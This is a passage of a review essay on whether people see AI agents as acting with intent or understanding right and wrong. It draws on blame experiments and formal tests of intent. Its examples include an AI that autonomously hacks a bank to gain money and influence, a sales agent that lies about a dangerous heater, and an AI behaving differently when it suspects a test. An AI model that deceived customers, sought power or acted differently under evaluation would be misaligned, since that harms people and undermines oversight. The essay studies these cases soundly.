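Most of these studies use machines that are not AI agents in the current sense. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closer. Its five experiments, with participants from Britain and the United States, all use a story about a general-purpose AI and a user named Henry Brown. In the story, somebody hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, causing millions of dollars in losses. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could foresee the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

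In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the accounts. They gave the AI 78 points of blame and Brown 45. Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied who made the decisions. In one version, Brown tells the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts. In another, he asks only for money, as before. In the third, he asks for nothing and only tells the AI that he has political projects and wants funds for a campaign. The AI then decides to hack the bank, reasoning that money would increase its own influence. The table gives the average ratings.

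| What the AI chose | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Foreseeability: AI | Foreseeability: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal nor means | 47 | 87 | 62 | 82 | 52 | 81 |
| The means | 74 | 50 | 80 | 51 | 69 | 42 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 | 78 | 48 | 69 | 41 |

The AI carried out the same hack each time. When it chose the hack itself, its blame rose by 26 points and the user's fell by 37. When it also chose the goal, blame didn't change further, even though the AI was seeking power for itself. Choosing a criminal method seems to have been enough to make the AI the main culprit.

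On the narrow definition of intent, the AI intends the hack in all three versions, because even under orders it breaks into the accounts to get the money. People's judgments depended instead on whose idea the hack was. Carro and Lagnado similarly report that participants saw the main cause as whoever acted knowingly, purposefully and without outside constraint.

Participants thought an AI that followed an order to rob a bank was less able to foresee the losses than one that thought of the robbery itself. This is odd, because the first AI can predict the losses at least as well. Participants may have first decided that the user was the guilty party and then adjusted what they thought the AI could foresee, as in the "backwards inference" from outcomes to states of mind. It is also surprising that Brown got 49 points of blame in the third version, where he asked for nothing.

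### Following orders

The third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI told Brown either to hack the bank or only to generate money, and Brown did the hacking. Combining its 160 participants with those from the second experiment shows how much blame a human and an AI get in the same role.

| Role | Blame if an AI does it | Blame if a human does it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 57 | 87 |
| Hacks the bank on those orders | 47 | 87 |
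| Asks only for money | 26 | 50 |
| Decides to hack the bank when asked only for money | 74 | 94 |

People blamed the human more in every role. The gap was widest for following orders, at 40 points, and half as wide when the hacker had chosen the hack. Acting on orders greatly reduced blame for the AI but barely reduced it for the human. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that a human can refuse, so people assume that one who follows a criminal order shares its aim. People may not think an AI has the same freedom. If so, they could come to judge AI agents more harshly for following harmful orders as they learn that many models refuse some requests.

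The wording may have influenced these ratings. The researchers called Brown "malicious" when he ordered the hack and called the AI "rogue" when it gave the order. When the AI chose the hack, they wrote that it "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously". Participants therefore learned who made the decision but also got strong hints about whom to hold responsible.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI in two

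In the fourth experiment, the story also involved the company that developed the AI. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had learned in testing that the AI could find ways to attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the user 88 points of blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. In another version, the AI chose the hack, and the developer had failed to test it properly. Participants gave the developer 82 points, the AI 68 and the user 36, although the user had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised.

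The developer didn't want anyone to rob a bank in either version, but people blamed it heavily in both. They blamed it about as much for skipping the tests as for ignoring the results, although they thought it could foresee the losses more easily when it ignored the results. High blame therefore doesn't show that people see an intention to harm, since they can blame a party for something it should have prevented. This applies to the AI's scores too.

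Adding the developer did not significantly change the ratings of the AI, but it did reduce blame for the user who had asked only for money, from 50 in the second experiment to 36. Part of that drop may be due to the second experiment's story, which also mentioned his wish to fund a political campaign. The first experiment is a closer comparison because it left out the campaign, and his blame rating there was 45.

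The fifth experiment divided the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and worked out the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. When the user ordered the hack, participants blamed the two parts about equally (48 and 50 points). When the AI chose the hack, they gave 70 points to the language model, 79 to the tool and only 28 to the user. If blame depended only on intent, the language model should have received more than the tool, because it did the planning. Participants seem to have given at least as much weight to which part took the money as to which part planned it. But the story said that the tool acted "autonomously", so some participants may have thought that it made decisions too.

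Carro and Lagnado didn't ask participants in any of the five experiments whether the AI meant to rob the bank or understood that hacking is wrong. They inferred its intention from the story, and they acknowledge that this intention could be more ambiguous because, for example, an AI might realise that someone is testing it. A participant who gave the AI 74 points of blame could have believed that it knew theft was wrong or that it had no idea what theft is.

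### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement over whether people blame AI more or less than humans comes from which human the AI is compared with. Wilson and colleagues compared the AI with a human in its place and found that people saw less intention in the AI and blamed it less. Carro and Lagnado's first experiment compared the AI with its own user, and people blamed the AI more. Both patterns appear in the role-swap table, where an AI that decides to hack a bank gets 74 points, compared with 50 for the user who asked it for money and 94 for a human who makes the same decision.

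People may also be more willing to say that an AI meant to do something when the harmful act serves a goal they can recognise. Hacking a bank is a way of getting money, so it is easy to see as part of a plan. The beauty-contest judge had no obvious reason to prefer light-skinned women, so its choices look like a defect.

The way researchers describe the machine also affects whether people think it means to do harm. Stuart and Kneer told participants what the robot knew and that it could make its own decisions, whereas people who read about a real failure have to work out what was going on inside the software. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, a few sentences about the robot's concepts and abilities changed what people thought it knew. News reports also vary in how they describe AI agents, and a report that an agent "decided" to deceive a customer may create the impression of intent as much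 as convey it.

More autonomy doesn't always lead people to hold an AI more responsible. Letting the AI choose the means made a large difference, but letting it choose the goal as well made no detectable difference. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger had earlier compared AIs that acted alone, acted under human supervision or only gave advice. According to Stuart and Kneer's summary of the results, people typically thought the AI was less at fault than the human.

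The shop's instructions to the sales agent would probably matter a great deal. If the shop had told it to assure customers that the heater was safe, people would probably think the shop meant to deceive the buyer. If the shop had told it only to sell the heater and the agent made up the lie on its own, more people would probably say that the agent meant to deceive her, though fewer than would say so of a human assistant who told the same lie.

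## Do people think an AI understands right and wrong?

Someone who thinks the sales agent meant to deceive the buyer may still wonder whether it understood what was wrong with that. Researchers have seldom asked people this question about AI. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) drew on 36 studies of what makes machines seem like moral agents. Few of these studies used direct measures, which are recent, so the review also relied on indirect signs such as blame. However, people also blame those they consider morally ignorant.

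The best direct evidence comes from *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), in which Myers and Everett report nine studies with 3,895 participants that tested whether people assume a more intelligent AI is also more moral. They preregistered at least eight of the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data.

### Understanding morality and caring about it

In the earlier studies, participants rated how "moral" someone or something was. One study described either a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI. Each went from very low to extremely high intelligence, Tom through a new pill and the AI through a breakthrough in machine learning. The AI's average morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 out of 7, and Tom's from 3.99 to 4.22. So people expected an unintelligent man to be fairly moral, but not an unintelligent machine. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human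 morality as intuitive but think a machine would have to reason its way to being moral.

These ratings are ambiguous, because a "moral" AI could be one that knows right from wrong or one that means well. The later studies therefore measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Competence was the average of three ratings: how much moral knowledge the agent has, how well it can predict when its actions will turn out morally good or bad, and how well it can justify its actions. Motivation was the average of ratings for wanting to avoid harm, wanting to help others and caring about fairness.

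The question about moral knowledge comes closest to what we want to know about the sales agent. Participants rated how far the agent knows our moral norms and can "understand when and why we say certain things are morally wrong". This wording combines moral knowledge with moral understanding, and it concerns what people *say* is wrong. An anthropologist can know when and why a community condemns something without agreeing that it is wrong, and participants may have credited the AI with the same kind of knowledge. The published results give only the average of the three competence ratings, so they don't show how people answered this question by itself.

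Myers and Everett also narrowed the meaning of "intelligence" to the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A skilled burglar is intelligent in this sense, so the definition doesn't imply good morals.

In Study 2a, 353 people read that experts had found either Tom or OmegaAI to be very low or extremely high in this ability. The table gives the average ratings, out of 7, from the Myers and Everett supplement.

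| | Competence, low intelligence | Competence, high intelligence | Motivation, low intelligence | Motivation, high intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmegaAI | 2.08 | 4.01 | 2.77 | 4.03 |
| Tom | 3.05 | 5.64 | 3.79 | 4.65 |

People rated Tom higher than the AI on moral competence and moral motivation, and high intelligence raised both ratings for each of them. Myers and Everett report the size of these effects as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. Intelligence explained 50% of this variation for moral competence and 16% for moral motivation. So people thought a better planner would understand morality much better and care about it somewhat more.

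The averages also suggest that people make less of a distinction between understanding right and wrong and caring about it when they judge an AI than when they judge a man. Participants rated the intelligent Tom a full point higher for competence than for motivation, but gave the intelligent AI nearly the same score for both. People are familiar with intelligent men who know what is right and don't much care, but they may have no similar picture of an AI. Averages can, however, hide participants who did make the distinction.

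In Study 2b, each of the 362 participants rated the same agent before and after a leap in intelligence. Ratings of moral competence rose by about two and a half points for both the AI and Tom, while ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.75 points for the AI and 0.84 for Tom. For the changes in motivation, Myers and Everett report a Cohen's *d* of 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for Tom, where *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of participants' individual changes.

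The AI's moral motivation rating may have risen more than Tom's because it started lower and had more room to rise, so the larger rise doesn't necessarily show that people are especially quick to assume a cleverer machine cares more. The AI still ended up slightly below Tom (4.51 against 4.78). The two other studies that measured motivation, Study 2a and Study 3, found no significant difference between the AI and Tom in how much intelligence raised it. In Study 3, 365 people used a slider from −50 to 50 to say directly how much a leap in intelligence would change the agent. They expected moral competence to rise by 19 points for both, and moral motivation by 14 for the AI and 12 for Tom.

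In Study 3, participants who expected a larger rise in the agent's motivation also expected it to become more trustworthy. Among those who expected the same rise in motivation, a larger expected rise in competence was associated with slightly less trust. Myers and Everett attribute this to wariness of an agent that learns more about morality without caring more about it. If they are right, people may worry more about a sales agent that lies while understanding why lying is wrong than about one that lies without understanding.

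### Is it a mistake to expect this?

Myers and Everett think it is risky to infer morality from intelligence because of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis, asks how well a computer would have to play chess before it started feeding hungry people. On this view, getting better at selling heaters gives an AI no additional reason to care whether the heaters burn people.

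Some philosophers disagree. If moral truths are facts that a clever enough agent can discover, and nobody can truly recognise a moral reason without being moved by it, then intelligence could lead to good motives as well as moral knowledge. But few participants are likely to have had this argument in mind, and its second premise is controversial. Bonnie in Rosen's story, for example, seems to recognise that the cab isn't hers and take it anyway.

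Another defence of the participants is that more capable AI systems tend to match human moral judgments better. Myers and Everett reply that this is largely because developers train them to. People may therefore be right for the wrong reason, and a capable system without that training would mislead them. They also argue that training a model to behave as people prefer doesn't make it care about them. Their reply is more convincing about moral motivation than about moral competence, because a system that can plan well around people probably needs to know a good deal about what they condemn.

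### What the studies leave open

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom. They answered in 2023, according to the data record, Everett's *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (2026). ChatGPT was then about a year old at most, and few people had used an AI agent that acts by itself, so participants' views may have changed since. However, participants who said they knew more about AI mostly gave similar answers to those who said they knew less.

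OmegaAI is also imaginary, and participants read only a short description of it, in which they were told to accept the experts' assessment as correct. Most importantly, OmegaAI never does anything wrong. Someone who credits a clever AI with moral understanding in general might change their mind after hearing that it lied to a customer.

Study 1a comes closest to describing a wrongdoer. In it, experts rate Tom, a human, or OmegaAI as very low in morality. Participants trusted the immoral Tom less than the immoral AI (2.15 against 3.10 out of 7). Myers and Everett suggest that people may see an immoral human as cruel and an immoral AI as unable to tell right from wrong. If so, people give machines an excuse they don't give humans. However, participants thought the two were about equally dangerous (4.54 for Tom and 4.69 for the AI), and they weren't asked whether either one understood what it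 was doing. The description also defined morality as including both knowing the right thing to do and caring about others, so it implied that Tom and the AI each lacked both.

### Moral reasoning from a hidden source

People can also judge an AI's moral reasoning by reading it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. A computer passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't tell its answers from a human's. In the modified version, people first judged whose moral reasoning was better, without being told that a computer was involved.

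The 286 American participants read ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best answers from a group of 68 university students. For each pair, participants chose which author seemed more intelligent, virtuous, trustworthy and so on, or said they had no preference.

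Participants preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness, and had no clear preference on compassion, emotionality or bias. The typical participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent author three more times than they chose the student, and as the more virtuous author one more time. The preference was consistent across people but fairly small.

Almost all the participants believed they were rating humans, and only seven guessed that a machine had written any of the passages. Their attributions of virtue therefore don't show that people think an AI understands morality. The ratings are better evidence about the text than about how participants view machines.

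The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair and asked participants which one. Eighty percent of participants were right more than half the time. Many pointed to word choice and length as clues. Although participants had just preferred the chatbot's moral reasoning, they were not very willing to seek moral advice from AI in general (2.38 out of 5) and thought it rather unlikely that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence (2.62).

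Later research has complicated the original result. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style. *A moral Turing test* (2026) found no overall preference for human or AI answers when people said which justifications they agreed with. Participants identified the source correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. In the part of the study that used classic moral dilemmas, 153 people judged answers by 30 humans and two versions of GPT-3.5. These models are older and weaker than GPT-4, which may partly explain the different result.

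Other studies have compared AI with experts instead of students. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) report in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that a model's perceived expertise was comparable to an ethicist's. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, business students, academics and clergy found a model's ethical advice as valuable as a human expert's. The academics and clergy included specialists in ethics, who should be harder to impress with fluent writing. But a source can give valuable advice without understanding anything, as a good reference book does.

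### Should a machine decide?

People may accept a machine's moral reasoning and still not want it to make the decision. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked participants in the United States and Canada how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make various decisions. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Decision | Human | Machine |
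|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to perform risky surgery on a child, who then dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Whether to fire at a terrorist, with four children killed instead | 2.97 | 1.69 |

In the last two stories, the human and the machine make the same choice with the same result, so participants can't have objected only because they expected the machine to choose worse. Bigman and Gray also found the aversion when the decision turned out well. The surgery and missile stories described the machine as having no compassion and the human as having plenty, which could have made participants favor the human. The parole story left this out, and the difference was still large.

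Bigman and Gray argue that people are averse to machines making moral decisions because they think machines lack a complete mind. In the parole study, participants thought the machine had less agency than the human committee (2.73 against 3.88 out of 5) and far less experience (1.20 against 3.70), and both differences helped account statistically for the aversion. The twelve capacities they rated included planning, foresight, empathy and guilt, but not the ability to tell right from wrong. The study therefore can't show whether people reject machine decisions because they think machines don't understand morality.

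People might believe that a machine understands perfectly well why it matters whom we imprison, and still want a human to decide on parole because a human can be questioned, voted out or sued. We also don't let strangers make parole decisions just because they are wise.

The aversion was weaker when the machine only advised a human, and when the researchers made its superior expertise especially obvious. Describing the machine as more able to feel didn't reduce the aversion. More recently, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) also reports limited deference to machine advice. People also seem to have views about how a machine reasons. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports that people expect AI advisers to be more inclined than humans to judge acts by their overall consequences, and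 that they distrust advisers who reason this way.

### An experiment that would separate intent from moral understanding

None of this research shows how people judge an AI that does something wrong on purpose but doesn't understand that it is wrong. An experiment on this would have to vary intent and moral understanding independently in a story about an AI's wrongdoing, and a limited search found none that did. Kneer and Stuart varied a robot's concepts, which affects its factual knowledge; Carro and Lagnado varied whose idea the bank hack was; and Myers and Everett varied intelligence.

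The four versions of the heater case could serve as the basis for the missing experiment. Each participant would read one of them. In all four, the shop tells the agent only to sell its stock, the agent tells the buyer that the heater is safe, and the heater burns her. Two facts would change:

- *Intent.* Either the agent has read about the faulty wiring and lies to close the sale, or it has read a mistaken inspection report and believes the heater is safe.
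- *Moral understanding.* In earlier tests, the agent either could explain why deceiving customers is wrong and recognise unfamiliar kinds of deception, or could do neither.

Every version of the story should describe the agent as equally good at planning, because Myers and Everett's participants inferred moral competence from this kind of ability. Every version should also say that the agent chooses whichever reply it expects to sell more, regardless of what it understands about morality. Otherwise, participants might assume that the agent with moral understanding also cares more about customers, and the experiment could not separate the effects of understanding and motivation.

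The first factor still combines intent with factual knowledge, since the lying agent knows about the fault and the mistaken one doesn't. Another version could partly separate them by using an agent that knows this heater is faulty but thinks the buyer is asking about a different one. If people blame this agent about as little as the one with the mistaken report, then knowing about the fault can't alone explain the blame for the lie.

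Participants would rate how much blame the agent deserves. They would also say whether it meant to deceive the buyer, whether it knew this was wrong, whether it understood why, and whether it cared. Half should answer the blame question first, in case thinking about the agent's mind changes how much they blame it. The table shows what several hypotheses predict, using invented blame ratings from 1 to 7 to illustrate the patterns.

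| Hypothesis | Mistake, no moral grasp | Mistake, moral grasp | Lie, no moral grasp | Lie, moral grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the injury matters | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Intent matters, moral understanding doesn't | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Without moral understanding, intent adds nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Intent matters a lot, moral understanding a little | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

The first hypothesis is an extreme form of Hidalgo's claim that people judge machines by outcomes. In the third, the agent is like a toddler, whom people don't blame. The fourth resembles the results for humans with a bad moral education, whom people blame only slightly less.

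A useful way to compare the hypotheses is to ask how much more moral understanding adds to blame for a lie than to blame for a mistake:

(lie with grasp − lie without grasp) − (mistake with grasp − mistake without grasp)

This value is 0 under the first two hypotheses, 4 under the third and 1 under the fourth. The first two differ in whether they predict more blame for lies than for mistakes. Many of the ratings for OmegaAI had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that spread, roughly 70 participants per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a value of 1 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a value of 0.5 would take four times as many participants.

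In practice, moral understanding might also increase blame for mistakes. People could think that an agent with moral understanding should have seen how much the buyer was relying on its answer and checked the heater more carefully.

The questions about the agent's mind would test whether people confuse intent with moral understanding. The lying agent and the mistaken agent have the same test results in the story, so participants should judge their moral understanding to be the same. If participants think the liar understood more, they are inferring understanding from intent. They might reason that anyone who hides a fault must know it is shameful, but the agent could have hidden it only because it had worked out that buyers avoid faulty heaters.

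Another version worth adding would have the agent lie in a story that doesn't mention moral understanding, as most news reports don't. If people blame this agent as much as the one that understands, and also say it knew lying was wrong, they probably assume moral understanding unless told otherwise.

Finally, other participants should read the same stories about a human shop assistant. If a lack of moral understanding reduced blame by three points for the AI and one for the assistant, that would be good evidence that people consider moral ignorance a better excuse for a machine, perhaps because they think an adult should have learned not to lie to customers. But participants may not believe that the assistant is so ignorant, so the comparison would have to account for how much moral understanding they thought each had.

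## What would show that an AI agent meant it, or knew it was wrong?

To find out whether the sales agent lied on purpose, an investigator needs evidence about the agent itself. Under most definitions of intent that computer scientists have proposed, the main test is whether the agent would still have called the heater safe if doing so had not helped the sale.

### Defining intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, consider an agent that has beliefs about what its actions will cause and gives each possible result a value, or utility. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. They define three things such an agent can intend:

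- *An action.* The agent intended what it did if it could have done something else and expected no alternative to be better.
- *To affect something.* Suppose that the thing in question would turn out the same way even if the agent acted differently. If some alternative would then be at least as good, the agent intended to affect that thing.
- *A particular result.* Of the ways the thing could turn out, the agent intended the one it valued most.

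The third definition covers cases where the intended outcome doesn't happen. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, and intends that the patient survive, even if the patient dies during the operation.

In symbols, let *EU*(*a*) be the expected utility of the action taken, and let *EU*(*b* | *X* as under *a*) be the expected utility of an alternative *b* if *X* turned out as it would have under *a*. In the simplest case, the agent intends to affect *X* if, for some alternative *b*:

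*EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*b* | *X* as under *a*)

Here is the heater example with invented numbers. The agent values a sale at 10 points. It loses 1 point for a false statement, perhaps because the shop sometimes audits its messages, and it cares about nothing else. It expects ten kinds of buyer, all equally likely. If it lies, nine believe the heater is safe and buy it, and about half of those later get burned. If it tells the truth, only two buy, because they know how to repair the wiring. Lying is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points and telling the truth is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent lies. The table shows what happens if one result of the lie would happen whatever the agent said.

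| What would happen anyway | Value of lying | Value of telling the truth | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | Lie |
| The same nine buyers buy the heater | 8 | 9 | Tell the truth |
| The same nine buyers believe it is safe | 8 | 9 | Tell the truth |
| The same buyers get burned | 8 | 2 | Lie |

If nine buyers were going to buy the heater anyway, lying would only have lost the agent a point, so it intended to affect the sale. It also intended to affect what the buyers believed, since it would have had no need to lie if, say, the product page had already convinced them. But it would have lied even if the burns were going to happen anyway. The injury was therefore a side effect, even if the agent was certain that people would be burned.

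The 1-point deduction could represent fear of an audit or a faint moral scruple, and the agent's intentions would be the same either way.

The full definition is more complicated because an agent can have several reasons for what it does. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, and each death is worth 50 points to him. He would still plant it if either of them were going to die anyway, because he would gain from the other's death. Checking one death at a time would therefore suggest that he intended neither. Under the full definition, we can hold several results fixed together and find the smallest group that removes the agent's reason to act. Requiring the smallest group excludes side effects.

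The answer also depends on which alternatives we compare. Suppose the sales agent could have admitted the fault and cut the price. It would still have sold the heater to nine buyers, but earned only 6 points each time. Compared with this option, the lie was a way of keeping the price up rather than making the sale, since the agent would have made the sale anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right comparison, and about which events to treat as separate. An investigator who uses such a definition should say what the agent could have done instead.

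*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition but finds two faults in it. Its example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns a point whenever the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. This is the best result for the algorithm, but the algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm still intends this result, because the definition counts the best possible result as intended even if the algorithm can't influence it. The definition also fails to count the ordinary watching as intended, though that is what explains the algorithm's choice.

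Ward and colleagues' version looks at the particular circumstances, or settings, in which a result occurs. An agent following a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, intentionally causes the results *Y* in the settings *w* if there is an alternative policy π′ such that:

*EU*(π) ≤ *EU*(π′ | *Y* as under π in *w*)

Again, *Y* and *w* must be as small as possible. In the heater case, the agent intentionally causes seven of the nine kinds of buyer to buy. The other two kinds can repair the wiring and would have bought the heater anyway, so the agent didn't intentionally cause them to buy, although it lied to them too.

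### Testing intent through behaviour

These calculations assume that we know what the agent values and believes. For a real system we usually don't, so Ward and colleagues also give a definition that relies only on behaviour. If we guarantee a result and the agent then changes what it does, that result was among its reasons. They prove that the two definitions give the same answer for an agent that always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

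Researchers tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the problem alone. When the message added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin. This suggests that it had been trying to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to get the user to say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit until the user said the word. If the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting, so it didn't stop at just any mention of fruit.

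An investigator could do something similar with the sales agent by rerunning the conversation many times, which is impossible with a human shop assistant. In some reruns, the buyer would mention that she has already paid and can't get a refund. If the agent usually admits the fault in these reruns, the sale was probably its reason for lying. If it still calls the heater safe, it may believe this, or it may be lying for another reason, such as avoiding a complaint. Other reruns should change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the heater, to see how much the agent's answers vary anyway.

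One of Ward and colleagues' examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once the user already knew how. But the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a buyer who says that she has already paid might make the sales agent suspect a test. The investigator would need to try several wordings to rule out such effects.

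Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, take another approach, which compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done to bring about an event. Let *P* be the probability of the event under the agent's policy, and let *P*max and *P*min be the highest and lowest probabilities under any policy that seems a reasonable comparison. They define two measures:

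- scope of agency = *P*max − *P*min
- intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

The scope of agency measures how much influence the agent had. If it is low, the agent's behaviour reveals little about its intent. Otherwise, a quotient near 1 is evidence that the agent was trying to bring the event about, and one near 0 is evidence that it wasn't.

If lying sells the heater 90% of the time and telling the truth sells it 20% of the time, the scope of agency is 0.7 and the lying agent's quotient is (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1. If the agent had instead given a vague answer, such as "We've had no complaints", and this sold the heater 60% of the time, its quotient would be 0.57, which might not be enough evidence either way. For a longer conversation, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients and give more weight to the moments when the agent had more influence, so an earlier question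 about delivery dates would hardly affect the result.

But the same lie also gives buyers the greatest chance of being burned, about 45% compared with zero if the agent tells the truth, so the quotient for burning people is also 1. The measure can't distinguish a goal from a side effect when the same action maximises both.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues recommend analysing similar scenarios when the evidence is unclear, and these could be used to separate the two. Suppose the shop also stocks a sound heater that sells equally well. An agent that wants to burn people would keep recommending the faulty heater, while an agent that only wants sales would have no reason to prefer it. The counterfactual test leads to the same conclusion more directly because it is based on the agent's reason instead of how effective its action was.

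### Can an agent intend something without a plan?

A "model-free" reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which action tends to earn a reward in each situation. After training, it looks up what to do. It seems odd to say such an agent intends anything, since it can't predict what its action will cause.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that a model-free agent can have intentions even though it doesn't deliberate. People also act intentionally out of habit, without deliberating each time. Ashton and Franklin cite the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who holds that someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A trained agent arguably wants whatever earns it reward, and training has made it more likely to act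 in ways that earn reward. They admit that this may stretch the word "belief". They also suggest Duff's other test, whether the act would count as a failure, from the agent's own point of view, if the result didn't occur. Some agents keep an estimate of how much reward to expect, so a result could in a sense disappoint them.

They conclude that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when we consider it together with the environment it was trained in. But even the training environment can be misleading. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the right. It had been rewarded for reaching the coin, but had learned to reach the end of the level. A system's behavior when circumstances change is therefore stronger evidence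 of its intent than the reward it was trained on.

The dispute matters less for language-model agents that write out their plans, although a single reply may still be more like a habit than a planned act. Suppose the sales agent's training taught it to reassure customers, and it never connected the customer's question with the inspection report. Its reply would then help make the sale without being a lie. An investigator therefore needs evidence of what the agent took to be true as well as what it was trying to achieve.

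Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose measuring how far a system behaves like something with intentions, which they call functional intentionality. Evaluators would score it from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities:

- purpose: it pursues a stable objective;
- foresight: it anticipates what its actions will lead to;
- volition: it starts things without being prompted;
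- temporal commitment: it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions;
- coherence: its steps fit its goals.

The average places a system at one of five levels, from level 0, for systems that mostly react, to level 4, for averages of at least 3.6. In their hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision scores about 3.0, which puts it at level 3. They suggest that a lawyer should then approve the important clauses in its contracts. Developers could also lower a system's level by limiting its memory or how far ahead it plans.

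This is a proposal for deciding how closely to supervise a system, and Chiappetta and Mahari say nobody has validated it yet. It can't show whether the sales agent lied, since a system at level 4 can make an honest mistake. The average can also hide an important gap. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else would average 3.2 and reach level 3, even though it couldn't foresee what its actions would cause.

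### Testing moral knowledge and understanding

None of these measures of intent shows whether the agent knew that lying was wrong. The simplest check is to ask it. A language model will almost certainly say that deceiving a customer about a dangerous product is wrong, but it may only be repeating the many similar statements in its training data.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) also distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. It defines a competent model as one that gives morally appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The two are hard to tell apart because a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem.

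UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes some of the recommended tests. One is to use misleading questions that can't have appeared in the model's training data. For example, a model that merely matches familiar patterns might condemn as incest a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. Another test is to ask the same question in different formats, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers when picking from a list and when replying briefly in their own words. It is also important to vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference.

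For the sales agent, a relevant change would be making the buyer an electrician who has already seen the scorched plug and asks, as a joke, whether the heater is safe. The agent should recognise that saying yes would no longer deceive anyone. Changing the heater's brand would be irrelevant. An agent that changes its verdict in response to relevant changes but not irrelevant ones, across many unfamiliar cases, has some of the abilities on Hills's list. An agent that has only memorised "lying to customers is wrong" should do worse.

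Haas and colleagues also discuss pluralism, the fact that moral views differ between cultures and domains. This makes it harder to define the right answer to a test. It is a smaller problem in the heater case, since few moral traditions approve of hiding a dangerous fault from a buyer, but it matters more when a sales agent exaggerates a product's popularity.

Most existing tests fall short of these recommendations. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers and found that they mostly test whether models agree with human verdicts on prepared cases. The writer of such a case has already picked out what matters, whereas a real sales agent would have to notice one line about wiring among hundreds of product notes and messages.

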